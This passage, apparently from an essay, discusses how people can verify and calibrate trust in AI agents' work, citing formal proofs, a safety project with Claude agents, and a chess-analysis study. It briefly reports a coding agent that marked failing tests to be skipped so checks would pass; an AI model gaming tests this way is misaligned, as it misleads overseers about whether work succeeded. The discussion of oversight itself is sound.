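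The problem is less serious when a result is easier to check than to produce. A traveller can see that a booking is in economy without knowing how the agent searched thousands of fares. Computers can check each step of a formal proof, whoever wrote it. In science, King points out, an experiment tests a hypothesis against a world that isn't trying to deceive anyone. In one safety project that gentic.news describes, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week. People can measure how much of the gap the agents closed even if they couldn't have closed as much themselves.

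The value of a measurement like this depends on what it measures. The coding agent that marked failing tests to be skipped would have satisfied anyone who checked only whether the tests passed. The results of work such as a business strategy or a medical research plan may take years to arrive, and until then a reviewer has little to judge it by except whether the argument seems convincing.

Regan's chess study suggests a partial way round this. His program spent much less time on each move than the players had, so it must have misjudged some moves, but its analysis of thousands of them still distinguished stronger play from weaker. Someone with imperfect judgement could likewise check a large sample of an agent's past work to decide how much to trust it. That would help them set limits on the agent's authority, but it would not show whether the agent's next irreversible action would be a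 mistake.
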